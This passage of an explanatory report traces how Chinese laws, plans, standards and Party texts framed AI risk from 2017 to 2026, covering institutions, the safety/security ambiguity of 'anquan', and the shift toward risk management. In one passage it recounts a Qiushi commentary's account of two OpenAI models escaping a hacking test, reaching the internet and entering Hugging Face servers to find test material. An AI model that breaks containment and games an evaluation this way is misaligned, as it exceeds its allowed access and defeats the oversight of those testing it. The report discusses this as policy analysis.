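# How Chinese official and academic texts frame AI risk: safety, ethics and practical risk management

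## Who writes Chinese texts on AI risk, and how much weight do they carry?

Chinese texts on AI risk are the speeches, plans, laws, rules, technical standards, reports and articles in which the Chinese Communist Party, the state and Chinese scholars describe what could go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI) and what to do about it. The usual starting point is July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan. It was mostly a plan for growth, meant to make China the world leader in AI by 2030, but it also set a rough timetable for regulation. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an online index of official documents, lists 40 from that plan to October 2026, including a position paper on military AI, rules for AI weather services and opinions on AI and jobs.

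Chinese texts on AI risk differ enormously in authority, so comparing the wrong two would show a change that never happened. Many of the early texts are lists of principles, and many of the later ones contain test procedures and catalogues of risks, but this difference alone doesn't show that practical risk management is replacing the language of safety and ethics. Even the index's 40 "official" documents include two drafts of an AI law that scholars wrote and the legislature has never adopted.

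### Which texts bind anyone

Chinese law has four tiers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, list them in descending order: laws from the National People's Congress (the legislature), administrative regulations from the State Council, rules from ministries and local governments, and "normative documents", which fill gaps where the higher texts are vague. Party documents stand outside this ladder and, in practice, above it. Technical standards stand beside it. From most to least authoritative, the main types are roughly these:

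| Type of text | Example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches and Party decisions | Decision of the Party's Third Plenum, July 2024 | Officials, politically; companies only through later rules |
| Five-Year Plans | 15th plan, 2026–2030 | Government bodies, through budgets and agendas |
| Laws | Cybersecurity Law | Everyone within their scope |
| Departmental rules | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Companies that offer the services in question |
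| National standards | Basic safety requirements for generative AI services, 2025 | Everyone if mandatory; if "recommended", nobody on paper |
| Non-binding frameworks | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024–2026 | Nobody |
| Think-tank reports | White papers on AI-generated content | Nobody |
| Signed essays and scholarly articles | Scholars' draft AI laws | Nobody |

Speeches by Xi Jinping, the Party leader and president, carry the most authority but contain the least detail. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found that Xi sets the direction of AI policy and leaves the rest to others. Xi manages the details on some subjects, such as when he commented on ministry plans to curb private tutoring. Sheehan saw no sign that he had done so for the AI rules, and could often trace their provisions to think tanks and academics.

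The State Council's strategies are not much more specific. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, call them "wish lists" and say that ministries have considerable freedom in how they turn them into working rules. They add that drafters often include Xi's phrases to show alignment with him, not because the phrases require any particular measure. A slogan may therefore appear in many documents because drafters copied it from earlier ones.

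A Five-Year Plan creates no direct duty for companies, but officials build budgets and regulatory agendas around it, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an analysis by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. China has no general AI law, and in March 2026 Concordia AI did not think one was imminent. Legislators have instead been adding AI provisions to existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law.

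The rules that affect companies most are issued by government departments. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, led the drafting of the three main ones, which cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media ("deep synthesis") and generative AI. Companies that break them risk fines and other penalties. Other agencies co-sign the rules, and Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) notes that the order of the signatures is a rough guide to each agency's influence.

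Most standards are "recommended", so a company may ignore them, though one that follows them may be presumed to have complied with the law. In practice, they are hard to ignore. Before a company launches a public chatbot, it must file the model with the CAC. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) explains that the assessment for this filing tests the model on the risks in a technical document published in February 2024 by TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. That document is not law, but it helps determine whether a product may launch. In *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET's translation of the national standard that grew out of the document, the editors say it is unclear how far the stricter measures can be enforced, given how fiercely Chinese AI firms compete and how fast they release models.

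Scholarly articles are not binding, but they can influence regulation. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft that would have required developers of generative AI to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which is close to impossible. According to the Carnegie Endowment, scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July adopted many of the suggestions.

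Sheehan found the debate over AI rules unusually lively for China, though few participants test its limits. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) attributes the quietness of that debate to control rather than consent. A published essay is probably decent evidence of what people may propose in China, but weaker evidence of what its author believes, and weaker still of what the public believes.

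### The institutions and what each cares about

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) matters most. It belongs to both the Party and the state, but accounts of its exact place differ. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) puts it directly under the Party's propaganda department, while Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* puts it under the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body. The difference may not matter much, since the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, holds posts in all three. The CAC's original job is to control online content, and its AI rules began there. Its interests seem to have widened since. In September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control, meaning AI systems that act outside human direction and that people cannot reliably stop.

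TC260, which works under the CAC's guidance, writes the safety standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures. It draws its authors from many kinds of institutions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, became chair of a group on AI safety standards in 2026, and that the group's vice-chairs include people from the national cyber-emergency centre and a police research institute.

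The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) oversees research, and much of the early ethics writing comes from the ministry and groups close to it. An expert committee attached to MOST issued the governance principles of 2019 and the ethical norms of 2021. But MOST did not sign the rules on recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis, and it has played a smaller part in binding regulation than its early prominence would suggest.

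The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) deals with industrial uses of AI and, like MOST, generally prefers a lighter touch than the CAC. It also supervises the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that may publish more on AI governance than any of its peers. CAICT's experts have also worked closely with the CAC. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Arcesati and Creemers, discusses one of CAICT's white papers. Creemers sees in it a pattern common among experts close to the state, in which they study a technology, identify its benefits and risks, and then recommend what regulators should do. Such papers are therefore useful as early signs of policy.

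The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and does not want regulation to slow growth too much. It is the second-listed signatory of the 2023 generative AI rule, after the CAC. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) handles intelligence and threats to the state. It did not sign the main AI rules, but Asia Society warns that parts of the security apparatus are more powerful and less visible than the diplomats who speak for China abroad.

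University scholars have more say than a foreign reader might expect. Academics tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, whereas company executives often dominate the AI debate in the United States, according to Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, for example, chairs the Ministry of Science and Technology's expert committee and is founding dean of an institute that the foreign ministry relies on for AI expertise. Xue also backed the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions launched in 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) expect CnAISDA's handling of domestic and geopolitical pressures to shape discussion of the most advanced AI, in China and abroad.

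### One word for safety and security

In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, that China should "ensure that artificial intelligence is safe, reliable and controllable". Officials have repeated the phrase ever since, and its meaning in English depends on how it is translated.

The first adjective, *anquan* (安全), covers both safety, the absence of accidents, and security, protection from enemies and disorder. The last, *kekong* (可控), means "controllable" but does not specify who should control what. If *anquan* is translated as "safe", an engineer will read the sentence as a demand for systems that do not fail and that people can switch off, whereas "secure" makes it a demand that AI serve national security and that China not depend on foreigners for it. Sheehan thinks that for years the leaders meant something closer to the "secure" reading. Rebecca Arcesati of the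 Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* about a speech Xi gave in July 2026, likewise notes that "controllable" may refer to political control, to cybersecurity or to a preference for domestic technology.

Translators have differed over whether to write "safety" or "security". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a think tank's white paper uses "security" throughout, even in a passage on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, where an English reader would expect "safety". ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* uses both.

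Context often helps show whether a Chinese text means "safety" or "security". At the Third Plenum in July 2024, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about every five years, the Party leadership called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English translation. The passage as a whole is about disasters, food and drug safety and biological hazards, although the clause comes right after one on cybersecurity, which might suggest "security". Sheehan concludes that the leaders were concerned with large-scale threats to the public, not the political opinions of chatbots.

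That reading cannot be assumed to hold for every other text. China Media Project notes that the 2025 national standard's list of 31 safety risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. The same word can refer to a public disaster in a Party decision and a forbidden answer about Taiwan in a technical standard, so readers have to work out its meaning in each text.

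### Telling ethics language from risk management

*State, Society, and Market*, a study of Chinese AI governance, separates norms (shared beliefs about proper behaviour) from tools (the measures that put norms into practice). There is a similar distinction between two ways of writing about AI risk.

Safety and ethics language states values or general aims, such as "human-centred" or "safe and controllable", without naming an actor, test or deadline. Risk management identifies particular risks, grades them, and assigns tests, safeguards, duties and emergency steps to named actors. A quick way to classify a sentence is to ask who would have failed if nothing happened, and how anyone could tell. If there is no answer, the sentence is safety and ethics language.

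MOST's 2021 ethical norms include a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". This concerns one of the gravest proposed risks, but it counts as safety and ethics language because it doesn't assign anyone a task.

The 2025 national standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. This requirement is risk management because an inspector could count the questions. Many of them test for political obedience, but the label describes only how a text handles a risk, not whether foreigners would recognise that risk.

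The 15th Five-Year Plan is harder to classify. It calls for risk management over the whole life of an AI system, with "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". But the passage assigns no agency, threshold or date, and the only concrete risks Concordia AI found in the plan were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. By the definition above, the passage is still a general aim despite its risk-management vocabulary, so counting the word "risk" in such texts proves rather little.

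### Replacement, addition or conversion

In its annual work reports, the NDRC wrote of "integrating safety and ethics into AI R&D and applications" in 2025 and of "accelerating the construction of an AI safety risk prevention and control framework" in 2026. The later wording adds risk control and drops ethics, a change that can be read in at least three ways.

If the replacement reading is right and risk management is displacing ethics language, the absolute number of ethics terms should fall, new editions of a document should drop principles from the old ones, and agencies should stop issuing ethics texts.

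Addition means that texts keep their principles, often word for word, and add procedures. China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025) reported that a provision of this kind in the draft amendment to the Cybersecurity Law promised both better ethical standards and closer monitoring and assessment of safety risks. Addition lowers the share of ethics language as texts grow longer, but not the amount. Because replacement also lowers the share, distinguishing the two requires absolute counts as well.

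The conversion reading is that ethics itself becomes a procedure. The word "ethics" might then appear more often, but alongside review committees, forms and deadlines. The title of a 2023 document, the Measures for Scientific and Technological Ethics Review, is some evidence for this reading. Word counts don't help much in detecting conversion, because the evidence is in the text around the word.

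More than one of these may be true at once, at different ranks of text. A fair test compares texts of the same rank, plan with plan and standard with standard. A leader's speech from 2018 and a technical standard from 2025 would differ whatever their dates, because leaders state aims and standards committees write procedures. Across all the texts, part of the change in language may also come from a change in who was writing, since MOST's committee wrote much of the early ethics material and the CAC and TC260 wrote much of the later procedure.

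## How did official texts describe AI risk from 2017 to 2022?

The New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 has only a short passage on risk. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council warns that AI could change the structure of employment, disturb legal and social theories, violate personal privacy and strain international relations, with effects on economic security and social stability. A few lines earlier, the plan recommends using AI to maintain that same stability, because AI can detect changes in "group cognition" early.

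The Council promised "safe, reliable, and controllable" development, a formula that Xi Jinping repeated to the Politburo a year later. Its plan treated jobs as a near-term concern and social ethics as a long-term one. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a study from a German institute, lists unemployment among the leadership's long-term worries, alongside changes in social ethics, but the plan clearly places it in the near term.

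Parts of the plan's chapter on "guarantee measures" read like a 2025 document. The Council wanted an early-warning mechanism, testing methods and indicators, a shared test platform, accountability for designers and solutions for emergencies. It wanted safety laws for self-driving cars and service robots first, because those uses were already somewhat established. It also listed "robot alienation" as a problem for countries to study together. The plan doesn't define this term, but in Marxist usage alienation means that the things people make come to dominate them, so the phrase is probably an early reference to loss of control.

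However, the chapter assigns none of these safety tasks to a named agency. The only arrangement was an office at the science ministry (MOST) to carry out the plan as a whole. So most of the chapter states general aims in the vocabulary of risk management, much like the 15th Five-Year Plan nine years later.

In the plan, the State Council scheduled ethical norms and regulation together at each milestone, rather than ethics first. By 2020, China was to have initial "ethical norms, policies, and regulations in some areas". By 2025, it was to have a first system of laws and ethical norms, plus the ability to assess and control AI's security risks. By 2030, it was to have a fuller version of the laws and norms.

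### Principles and standards

The Ministry of Science and Technology's expert committee published its eight Governance Principles on 17 June 2019, under the subtitle "develop responsible AI" (发展负责任的人工智能). The committee named bias and discrimination, theft of personal data, data and platform monopolies, the digital divide and illegal uses of AI. Its fifth principle is *anquan kekong* (安全可控), which DigiChina translates as "secure/safe and controllable". Under this principle, AI systems should "gradually achieve" qualities such as auditability and traceability.

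The committee addressed the principles to "various parties related to AI development", which in practice gave no particular party responsibility for them. The eighth principle, "agile governance" (敏捷治理), comes closest to later concerns about frontier AI. It calls for continued research into the risks of "increasingly advanced AI", but doesn't specify who should do the research or how to use the results.

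In 2020 five bodies, including MOST and the internet regulator, the CAC, issued a guide to the technical standards that China would need. CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2021) is the full translation. The guide has eight branches, one of which, "security and ethics", applies across the other seven. The security half of that branch has six subdivisions, from data and models to testing and evaluation, and the guide names smart door locks and smart speakers as products that might need their own standards. The ethics half gets little more than a sentence, which mentions healthcare, transport and emergency rescue.

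Both halves of the document come from the same agencies and have the same rank, so the imbalance between them can't come from comparing a slogan with a technical text. Standards writers in 2020 probably knew how to specify a security test but not yet an ethical one.

On 5 January 2021 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a guide to preventing the "ethical security risks" of AI. SESEC, the European standards expert seconded to China, summarises these risks as harm to social values, individual rights and fairness, and uncertainty about who is responsible. The guide gives preventive measures for each stage, from research and design to deployment and use. *China standardises AI ethics*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, found nothing new in the guide's general principles but did find specific advice, such as building failsafe mechanisms that let a person intervene.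 The guide was voluntary, but it is early evidence that Chinese official bodies were turning ethical principles into practical risk management.

### Ethical norms and algorithm rules in 2021

The Ethical Norms that MOST's expert committee issued on 25 September 2021 are longer and more specific than its principles of 2019. They contain six basic requirements and 18 for particular activities. The first basic requirement is to be "people-centered" (以人为本). The fourth is to "ensure controllability and trustworthiness" (确保可控可信). To keep AI under human control, it gives people the right to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction at any time and stop a system at any time.

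The translation matters even here. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) uses the phrase "always under human control", while AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), part of an online collection of AI laws and policies, uses "meaningful human control", a stock phrase from the international debate on autonomous weapons. Readers of the AGORA version might think the committee had taken a position in that debate.

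The norms divide duties among those who manage, develop, supply and use AI. Managers should monitor risks systematically and set up early warning systems. Suppliers should prepare emergency mechanisms and plans for compensating losses. These duties are much closer to risk management than anything in the 2019 principles, but CSET's editors point out that the document contains no means of enforcement and no punishments.

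On 27 August 2021, four weeks before the norms appeared, the CAC released draft binding rules on recommendation algorithms for comment, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Registration requirement in Internet Information Service Algorithms Recommendation Management Regulations*. The CAC and three other agencies, including the police ministry and the market regulator, issued the final version on 31 December, and it took effect on 1 March 2022.

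The rule covers algorithms that recommend, rank, filter or generate content for users, and those that dispatch workers. The harms it addresses are mostly everyday ones: teenagers who can't stop scrolling, shoppers whom an app charges more because of their habits, workers whose pay and hours an algorithm sets, old people who fall for online fraud. Other articles ban fake accounts, fake likes and rigged lists of trending topics. In DigiChina's translation, the main duties of a company are these:

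- It must let users switch off personalised recommendations, or offer a version that doesn't target them, and let them delete the tags that the algorithm uses to describe them.
- It must explain itself to users when an algorithm has a major influence on their rights and interests.
- If its service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, it must file the algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch, together with a self-assessment report.
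- It must check its algorithms regularly and keep procedures for security incidents.

A company that violates most of these duties gets a warning and a deadline. If it refuses to comply or the case is serious, it is fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000), which is very little for a large platform, though regulators can also suspend updates to the service. Inspectors can at least open an app and look for the switch that turns off algorithmic recommendations. *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河*, a Chinese commentary translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, presents the switch as a world first and also discusses how hard the rule might be to implement.

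The same text also imposes political control. Companies must uphold "mainstream value orientations" (主流价值导向) and spread "positive energy" (正能量), a Party phrase for uplifting content. Regulators must also grade services, which is a basic tool of risk management. The first criterion is influence on public opinion, and others include the number of users and the importance of the data.

The CAC's rules also cover ethics. Article 7 requires companies to have a system for "technology ethics review" (科技伦理审查), and Article 8 forbids algorithms that violate ethics by, for example, leading users into addiction or excessive spending. Companies can be fined for violating either article. The final text has weaker fairness rules than the August draft, which barred "discriminatory or biased user tags". DigiChina's comparison of the two versions shows that the final text dropped those words, although the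 committee's principles and norms had both condemned discrimination. The final text kept a ban on unreasonable price differences.

### Position papers for other governments

On 13 December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN conference in Geneva on the treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. Xinhua (2021), the state news agency, quoted the Chinese ambassador calling it China's first proposal to regulate military uses of AI. In the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs warned of arms races, strategic miscalculation, escalating conflicts and the spread of military AI, which the domestic texts barely mention. It asked countries, "especially major countries", not to seek absolute military advantage.

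The ministry said that weapons "must be under human control" and that countries should try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It also proposed "tiered and categorized regulation", the approach the CAC was about to apply to recommendation algorithms. But the paper does not define the tiers, propose inspections or ban any particular weapon.

Wang (2022), in *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence*, reported in China Daily that China had submitted a second paper, on ethical governance, to a meeting of the same treaty's members on 16 November 2022. Most of its content is civilian, though, and much of the wording comes from the Ethical Norms of the year before. Those norms were voluntary and asked Chinese developers to make AI gradually verifiable, traceable, predictable and trustworthy. AGORA's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening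 Ethical Governance* (2022) proposes a duty for every government, which "should require" developers to do almost the same.

China asked governments to give priority to ethics and, in the same section of the paper, to plan for worst cases, set up early warning and manage AI by category and grade. It also warned against "exclusive groups" and the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development, risks that had little to do with the technology itself. In its military paper, China had objected in similar terms to stretching the idea of national security too far. Both papers presented limits on China's own access to technology as a problem of AI governance.

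### Ethics review and synthetic media in 2022

On 20 March 2022, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council jointly issued the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics, the highest-ranking ethics text of these years. The Opinions cover all of science, so they contain hardly any risks specific to AI, although they single out AI, medicine and the life sciences. Their slogans, in CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), include "tech for social good" (科技向善) and "governance at the source" (源头治理), meaning that institutions should deal with ethical problems before research begins. China Daily's *每日一词∣科技伦理治理 governance over ethics in science and technology* (2022) lists the five ethical principles in Chinese, and the fourth, "control risks rationally" (合理控制风险), makes risk control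 part of ethics.

The opinions provide for more oversight and enforcement than the earlier ethics texts. Universities, companies and other institutions that work on AI must set up ethics review committees. A national commission, with MOST as its secretariat, must list high-risk research, and anyone who wants to do such research must register it. Violators can lose funding and honours or be banned from government-funded projects, and Party members face Party discipline. Much of this needed further rules before it could work, and procedures for the reviews followed in 2023. The five principles in the 2022 opinions have lasted and match the first five of the nine in TC260's 2026 ethics guidelines, as SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026) shows.

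The CAC, the industry ministry and the police ministry issued final rules on synthetic media, or "deep synthesis" (深度合成), on 25 November 2022, according to China Law & Practice's *Provisions for the Administration of Deep Synthesis in Connection with Internet Information* (2023). The rules address fake news, rumours, impersonation and damage to the country's image.

The full text of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in AGORA, requires providers to verify users' real identities, review users' inputs and the system's outputs, and attach a technical mark to the outputs. Content that might mislead the public must carry a conspicuous label, which nobody may remove. Providers of tools for editing faces or voices must prompt users to get separate consent from the person concerned. Tools that generate faces or voices, or content that might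 touch on national security, need a security assessment, and app stores must check that providers have done theirs. The rules also cover text and "smart dialogue", so China had issued rules for chatbots five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They took effect on 10 January 2023.

The dates of the ethics texts and the binding rules overlap almost completely:

| Date | Ethics and principles | Binding rules |
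|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Draft opinions on science ethics | |
| 27 August 2021 | | Draft rule on recommendation algorithms |
| 25 September 2021 | Ethical Norms | |
| 13 December 2021 | Position paper on military AI | |
| 31 December 2021 | | Final rule on recommendation algorithms |
| 28 January 2022 | | Draft rules on synthetic media |
| 20 March 2022 | Final opinions on science ethics | |
| 16 November 2022 | Position paper on ethical governance | |
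| 25 November 2022 | | Final rules on synthetic media |

Official texts appear to have taken up ethics and risk management at about the same time. The principles of 2019 came two years before the first rule on recommendation algorithms, but DigiChina notes that the rule's ban on algorithmically generated fake news has a parallel in 2019 rules on online audio and video. There was also some overlap between the institutions working on ethics and on regulation. The CAC co-signed the standards guide of 2020, and its algorithm rule, issued eleven weeks before the Party's final opinions on science ethics, already called for ethics reviews.

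Up to 2022, China's binding rules dealt with harms that online services were already causing, or that officials feared they would cause to public order. The most serious risks, such as AI outside human control or dangers from much more advanced systems, appeared almost only in plans, principles and diplomatic papers, which gave nobody in China a specific task. Progress in risk management since then would mean setting tests and thresholds for those risks and making specific agencies responsible for them.

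## How have China's leaders and Party publications described AI risk since 2023?

At a routine meeting on the economy on 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo told officials to value the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. It also told them to "take risk prevention seriously" (重视防范风险). The official summary of the meeting did not name any risks or make anyone responsible for preventing them.

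The Third Plenum's decision of July 2024 was a little more specific, calling for "oversight systems" for AI safety in a passage on public safety that also covered disasters. Sheehan took this as a sign of concern about large-scale threats. A separate passage, on managing the internet and public opinion, asked for better mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI. Both concerns recur in the leadership texts of the next two years, though seldom in the same text.

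### Xi's instructions of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session on AI that the technology brings unprecedented opportunities and also "risks and challenges never encountered before". Zhang Xin quotes the line in *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* ("How to keep a firm hold on the initiative in AI governance"), an opinion piece for the newspaper Global Times. Xi asked for faster work on laws, policies, application rules and ethical guidelines, and for a system of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response.

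These functions weren't new. The State Council had already asked for early warning and emergency solutions in its 2017 plan. But now the request came from Xi, whose phrases drafters tend to copy. Emergency response is probably the most telling of the three, because asking for it means accepting that prevention can fail.

Xi's instructions also included ethical guidelines, which he listed just before the monitoring system. This suggests that Party leaders were adding risk management to ethics rather than replacing ethics with it.

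Xi did not say what the risks were, but Zhang listed several, including biased algorithms, data abuse, deepfakes, job losses and loss of control over the technology. Zhang also blamed "certain Western countries" for adding to the risks by blocking China's access to technology. In Chinese official writing, the leader commonly sets out the framework while commentators with far less authority name the dangers, which makes the leadership's own fears hard to identify.

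### The Five-Year Plan and the work report

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, addresses AI safety and governance in several sections, according to Concordia AI's review of the plan's 30 mentions of AI. It calls for strengthening algorithm registration and security assessments, improving laws and ethics guidelines, and promoting "full AI lifecycle risk management". The previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of research and referred only briefly to "accelerating AI safety technology innovation".

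Registration and assessment are the firmest items on that list, because both already exist and companies can fail them. The lifecycle passage, which covers monitoring, early warning and emergency response, closely follows what Xi said eleven months earlier. Much of the plan's language on developing AI repeats almost word for word the government's August 2025 "AI+" policy on spreading AI through the economy. The plan is therefore good evidence that Xi's instructions had become national policy, though it offers little evidence that the drafters had separate concerns.

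The plan also calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". According to Concordia AI, this was the first appearance of AGI in a major national policy document since the Politburo's brief mention in 2023. The wording is cautious and doesn't commit China to a timeline or method. The Chinese term (通用人工智能) can also mean "general artificial intelligence", which sounds less dramatic in English. The only concrete risks the plan lists are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, not the dangers people usually associate with AGI.

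Concordia AI considers the lack of specific risks sensible in a document that has to last five years. That is partly fair, but the document also lists "more efficient model training and inference methods" and swarm intelligence as technical priorities, and those may well become outdated sooner than a list of risks would.

They were also more specific about jobs. The plan calls for monitoring AI's effects on the labour market, helping firms keep workers, retraining people and assisting those who need work. Unemployment isn't among the three concrete risks Concordia AI picked out, but it may be the harm to which the plan gives the most practical response.

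Premier Li Qiang's government work report, delivered at the same meeting of the legislature, contains much less. The 2024 report only briefly mentioned AI innovation and the AI+ policy, and the 2025 report added specific technologies, such as large models and AI-enabled phones. In 2026 Li called for "improving AI governance", the first mention of AI governance in any of these reports. He also wanted faster adoption of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy.

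People with less power made more concrete proposals. Miao Wei, a former industry minister who sits on the standing committee of China's main political advisory body, wrote in *People's Daily* that several departments should jointly run an emergency mechanism for AI, with regular drills. An inspector could check whether a drill had taken place, but could not check "risk early warning" in the same way. Qi Xiangdong, another member of the advisory body, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control, and called for more use of AI in cyber defence. Qi chairs a cybersecurity company, so he had a commercial interest in that proposal.

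### "Always under human control"

In his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi made four proposals, including one to "strengthen risk awareness and ensure safety and controllability". He asked for close attention to both "intrinsic" risks, which come from the technology itself, and "derivative" ones, which follow from it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". In a commentary two days later, Xinhua quoted him as asking again for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, this time alongside laws and regulations. It also quoted him as saying that "measures to prevent loss of control" (防范失控的措施) need timely improvement.

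"Under human control" (处于人类控制之下) is less ambiguous than the older official word, "controllable", because it clearly contrasts people with machines. It could still mean control by the Party.

The science ministry's expert committee had already used the phrase in its 2021 Ethical Norms, and TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework had described a loss-of-control scenario in September 2024. Xi therefore seems to have taken this language from expert bodies, while the Five-Year Plan took its language on monitoring and emergency response from him.

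In the same speech, given to foreign guests as well as Chinese officials, Xi asked countries to oppose stretching the concept of "national security" in AI and placing one's own security above that of others. Xinhua's reporters presented safety as a support for growth. They wrote that making AI trustworthy was not meant to shackle its development, and repeated Xi's comparison of AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

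A week later, the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published Zhong Yan's (2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who will take the blame for AI's possible loss of control?"), which illustrated the warning with a specific case. Zhong described how two OpenAI models had broken out of a test of their hacking skills. The models got onto the open internet and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for material about the test. Zhong compared them to a student who runs out of an exam to look for the answers in the teacher's desk.

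Zhong quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, who put the chance of complete loss of control at 10% to 20%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that more and more people regard the risk as real, blamed American policy for paying too little attention to safety, and cited the break-in as an example of the result. The commentary also included fairly practical advice for developers, such as defining which decisions an agent may take and keeping a record of its actions. But website commentaries are not binding, and *Qiushi*'s site publishes many of them.

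### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine. In its title, as translated by Cowhig (2026) in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls for a "strong security barrier" for AI and for its orderly development. "Security" is the right translation of *anquan* here.

Chen began with eight aspects of Xi's thinking on AI, including its role as a strategic industry and the principle that innovation is the driving force and security the baseline. Then came the risks. The financial portal JRJ (2026), in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* ("China's state security minister: AI development brings six major risks and challenges"), printed them in Chen's order:

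1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated fake accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and stir up conflict. Chen wrote that this directly threatens China's political system and ideology.
2. **Cyberattacks.** AI finds software flaws and builds malware faster, which endangers critical infrastructure. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
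3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign spies use AI to collect data, while careless Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign products. Open-source agents, such as one nicknamed "Lobster", can let outsiders take over a device.
4. **Technological monopoly.** Certain countries use export controls, standards and closed models to hold others back, in the name of national security.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can amplify bias, automated decisions blur responsibility, and the law lags behind.
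6. **Military change.** Whichever side has the better algorithms gains the initiative in war. Chen pointed to the use of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

Most of these dangers involve a human opponent, such as a propagandist, hacker, spy, rival government or enemy army. Only the fifth category is mainly about faults in AI systems and in the rules for them. Loss of control is not among the six, even though Xi had raised it two months earlier and the CAC, whose magazine carried the essay, had been writing about it since 2024. In her Bloomberg column *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, Thorbecke (2026) notes that Chen did not mention human extinction either. She thinks his main worry is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

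Chen's job explains some of this, since a minister of state security is likely to focus on espionage and threats to the political system. The essay is therefore strong evidence of how the security services view AI, but weaker evidence of how the whole leadership ranks the risks.

Chen's essay still carries considerable weight, though as a signed essay it creates no duties. Chen is both minister and Party secretary of the Ministry of State Security, and the choice of magazine suggests that the CAC had no objection. Caixin (2026), in *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* ("State security minister Chen Yixin writes on AI governance"), highlighted a passage that ties the essay to the Five-Year Plan's tasks on national security.

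The essay is also in tension with Xi's July speech, in which he objected to stretching the concept of national security in AI. Chen repeated that objection in the fourth category, yet placed the whole subject under Xi's "holistic approach to national security", a doctrine broad enough to cover ideology, technology, data and public order. American officials could use a similarly broad view of national security to justify restricting chip exports.

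Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that China dismissed American calls that week to slow AI development, even as Chen published his warnings about AI.

### The *Qiushi* essay

Two months later the Party's theory journal printed a much more dramatic warning in Qing Yuan's (2026) article *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The article ran in the journal's 22nd issue of the year, which appeared online on 16 November. Eleven days later the journal's website ran *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), a digest that reproduces the passage on dangers almost in full but omits the remedies.

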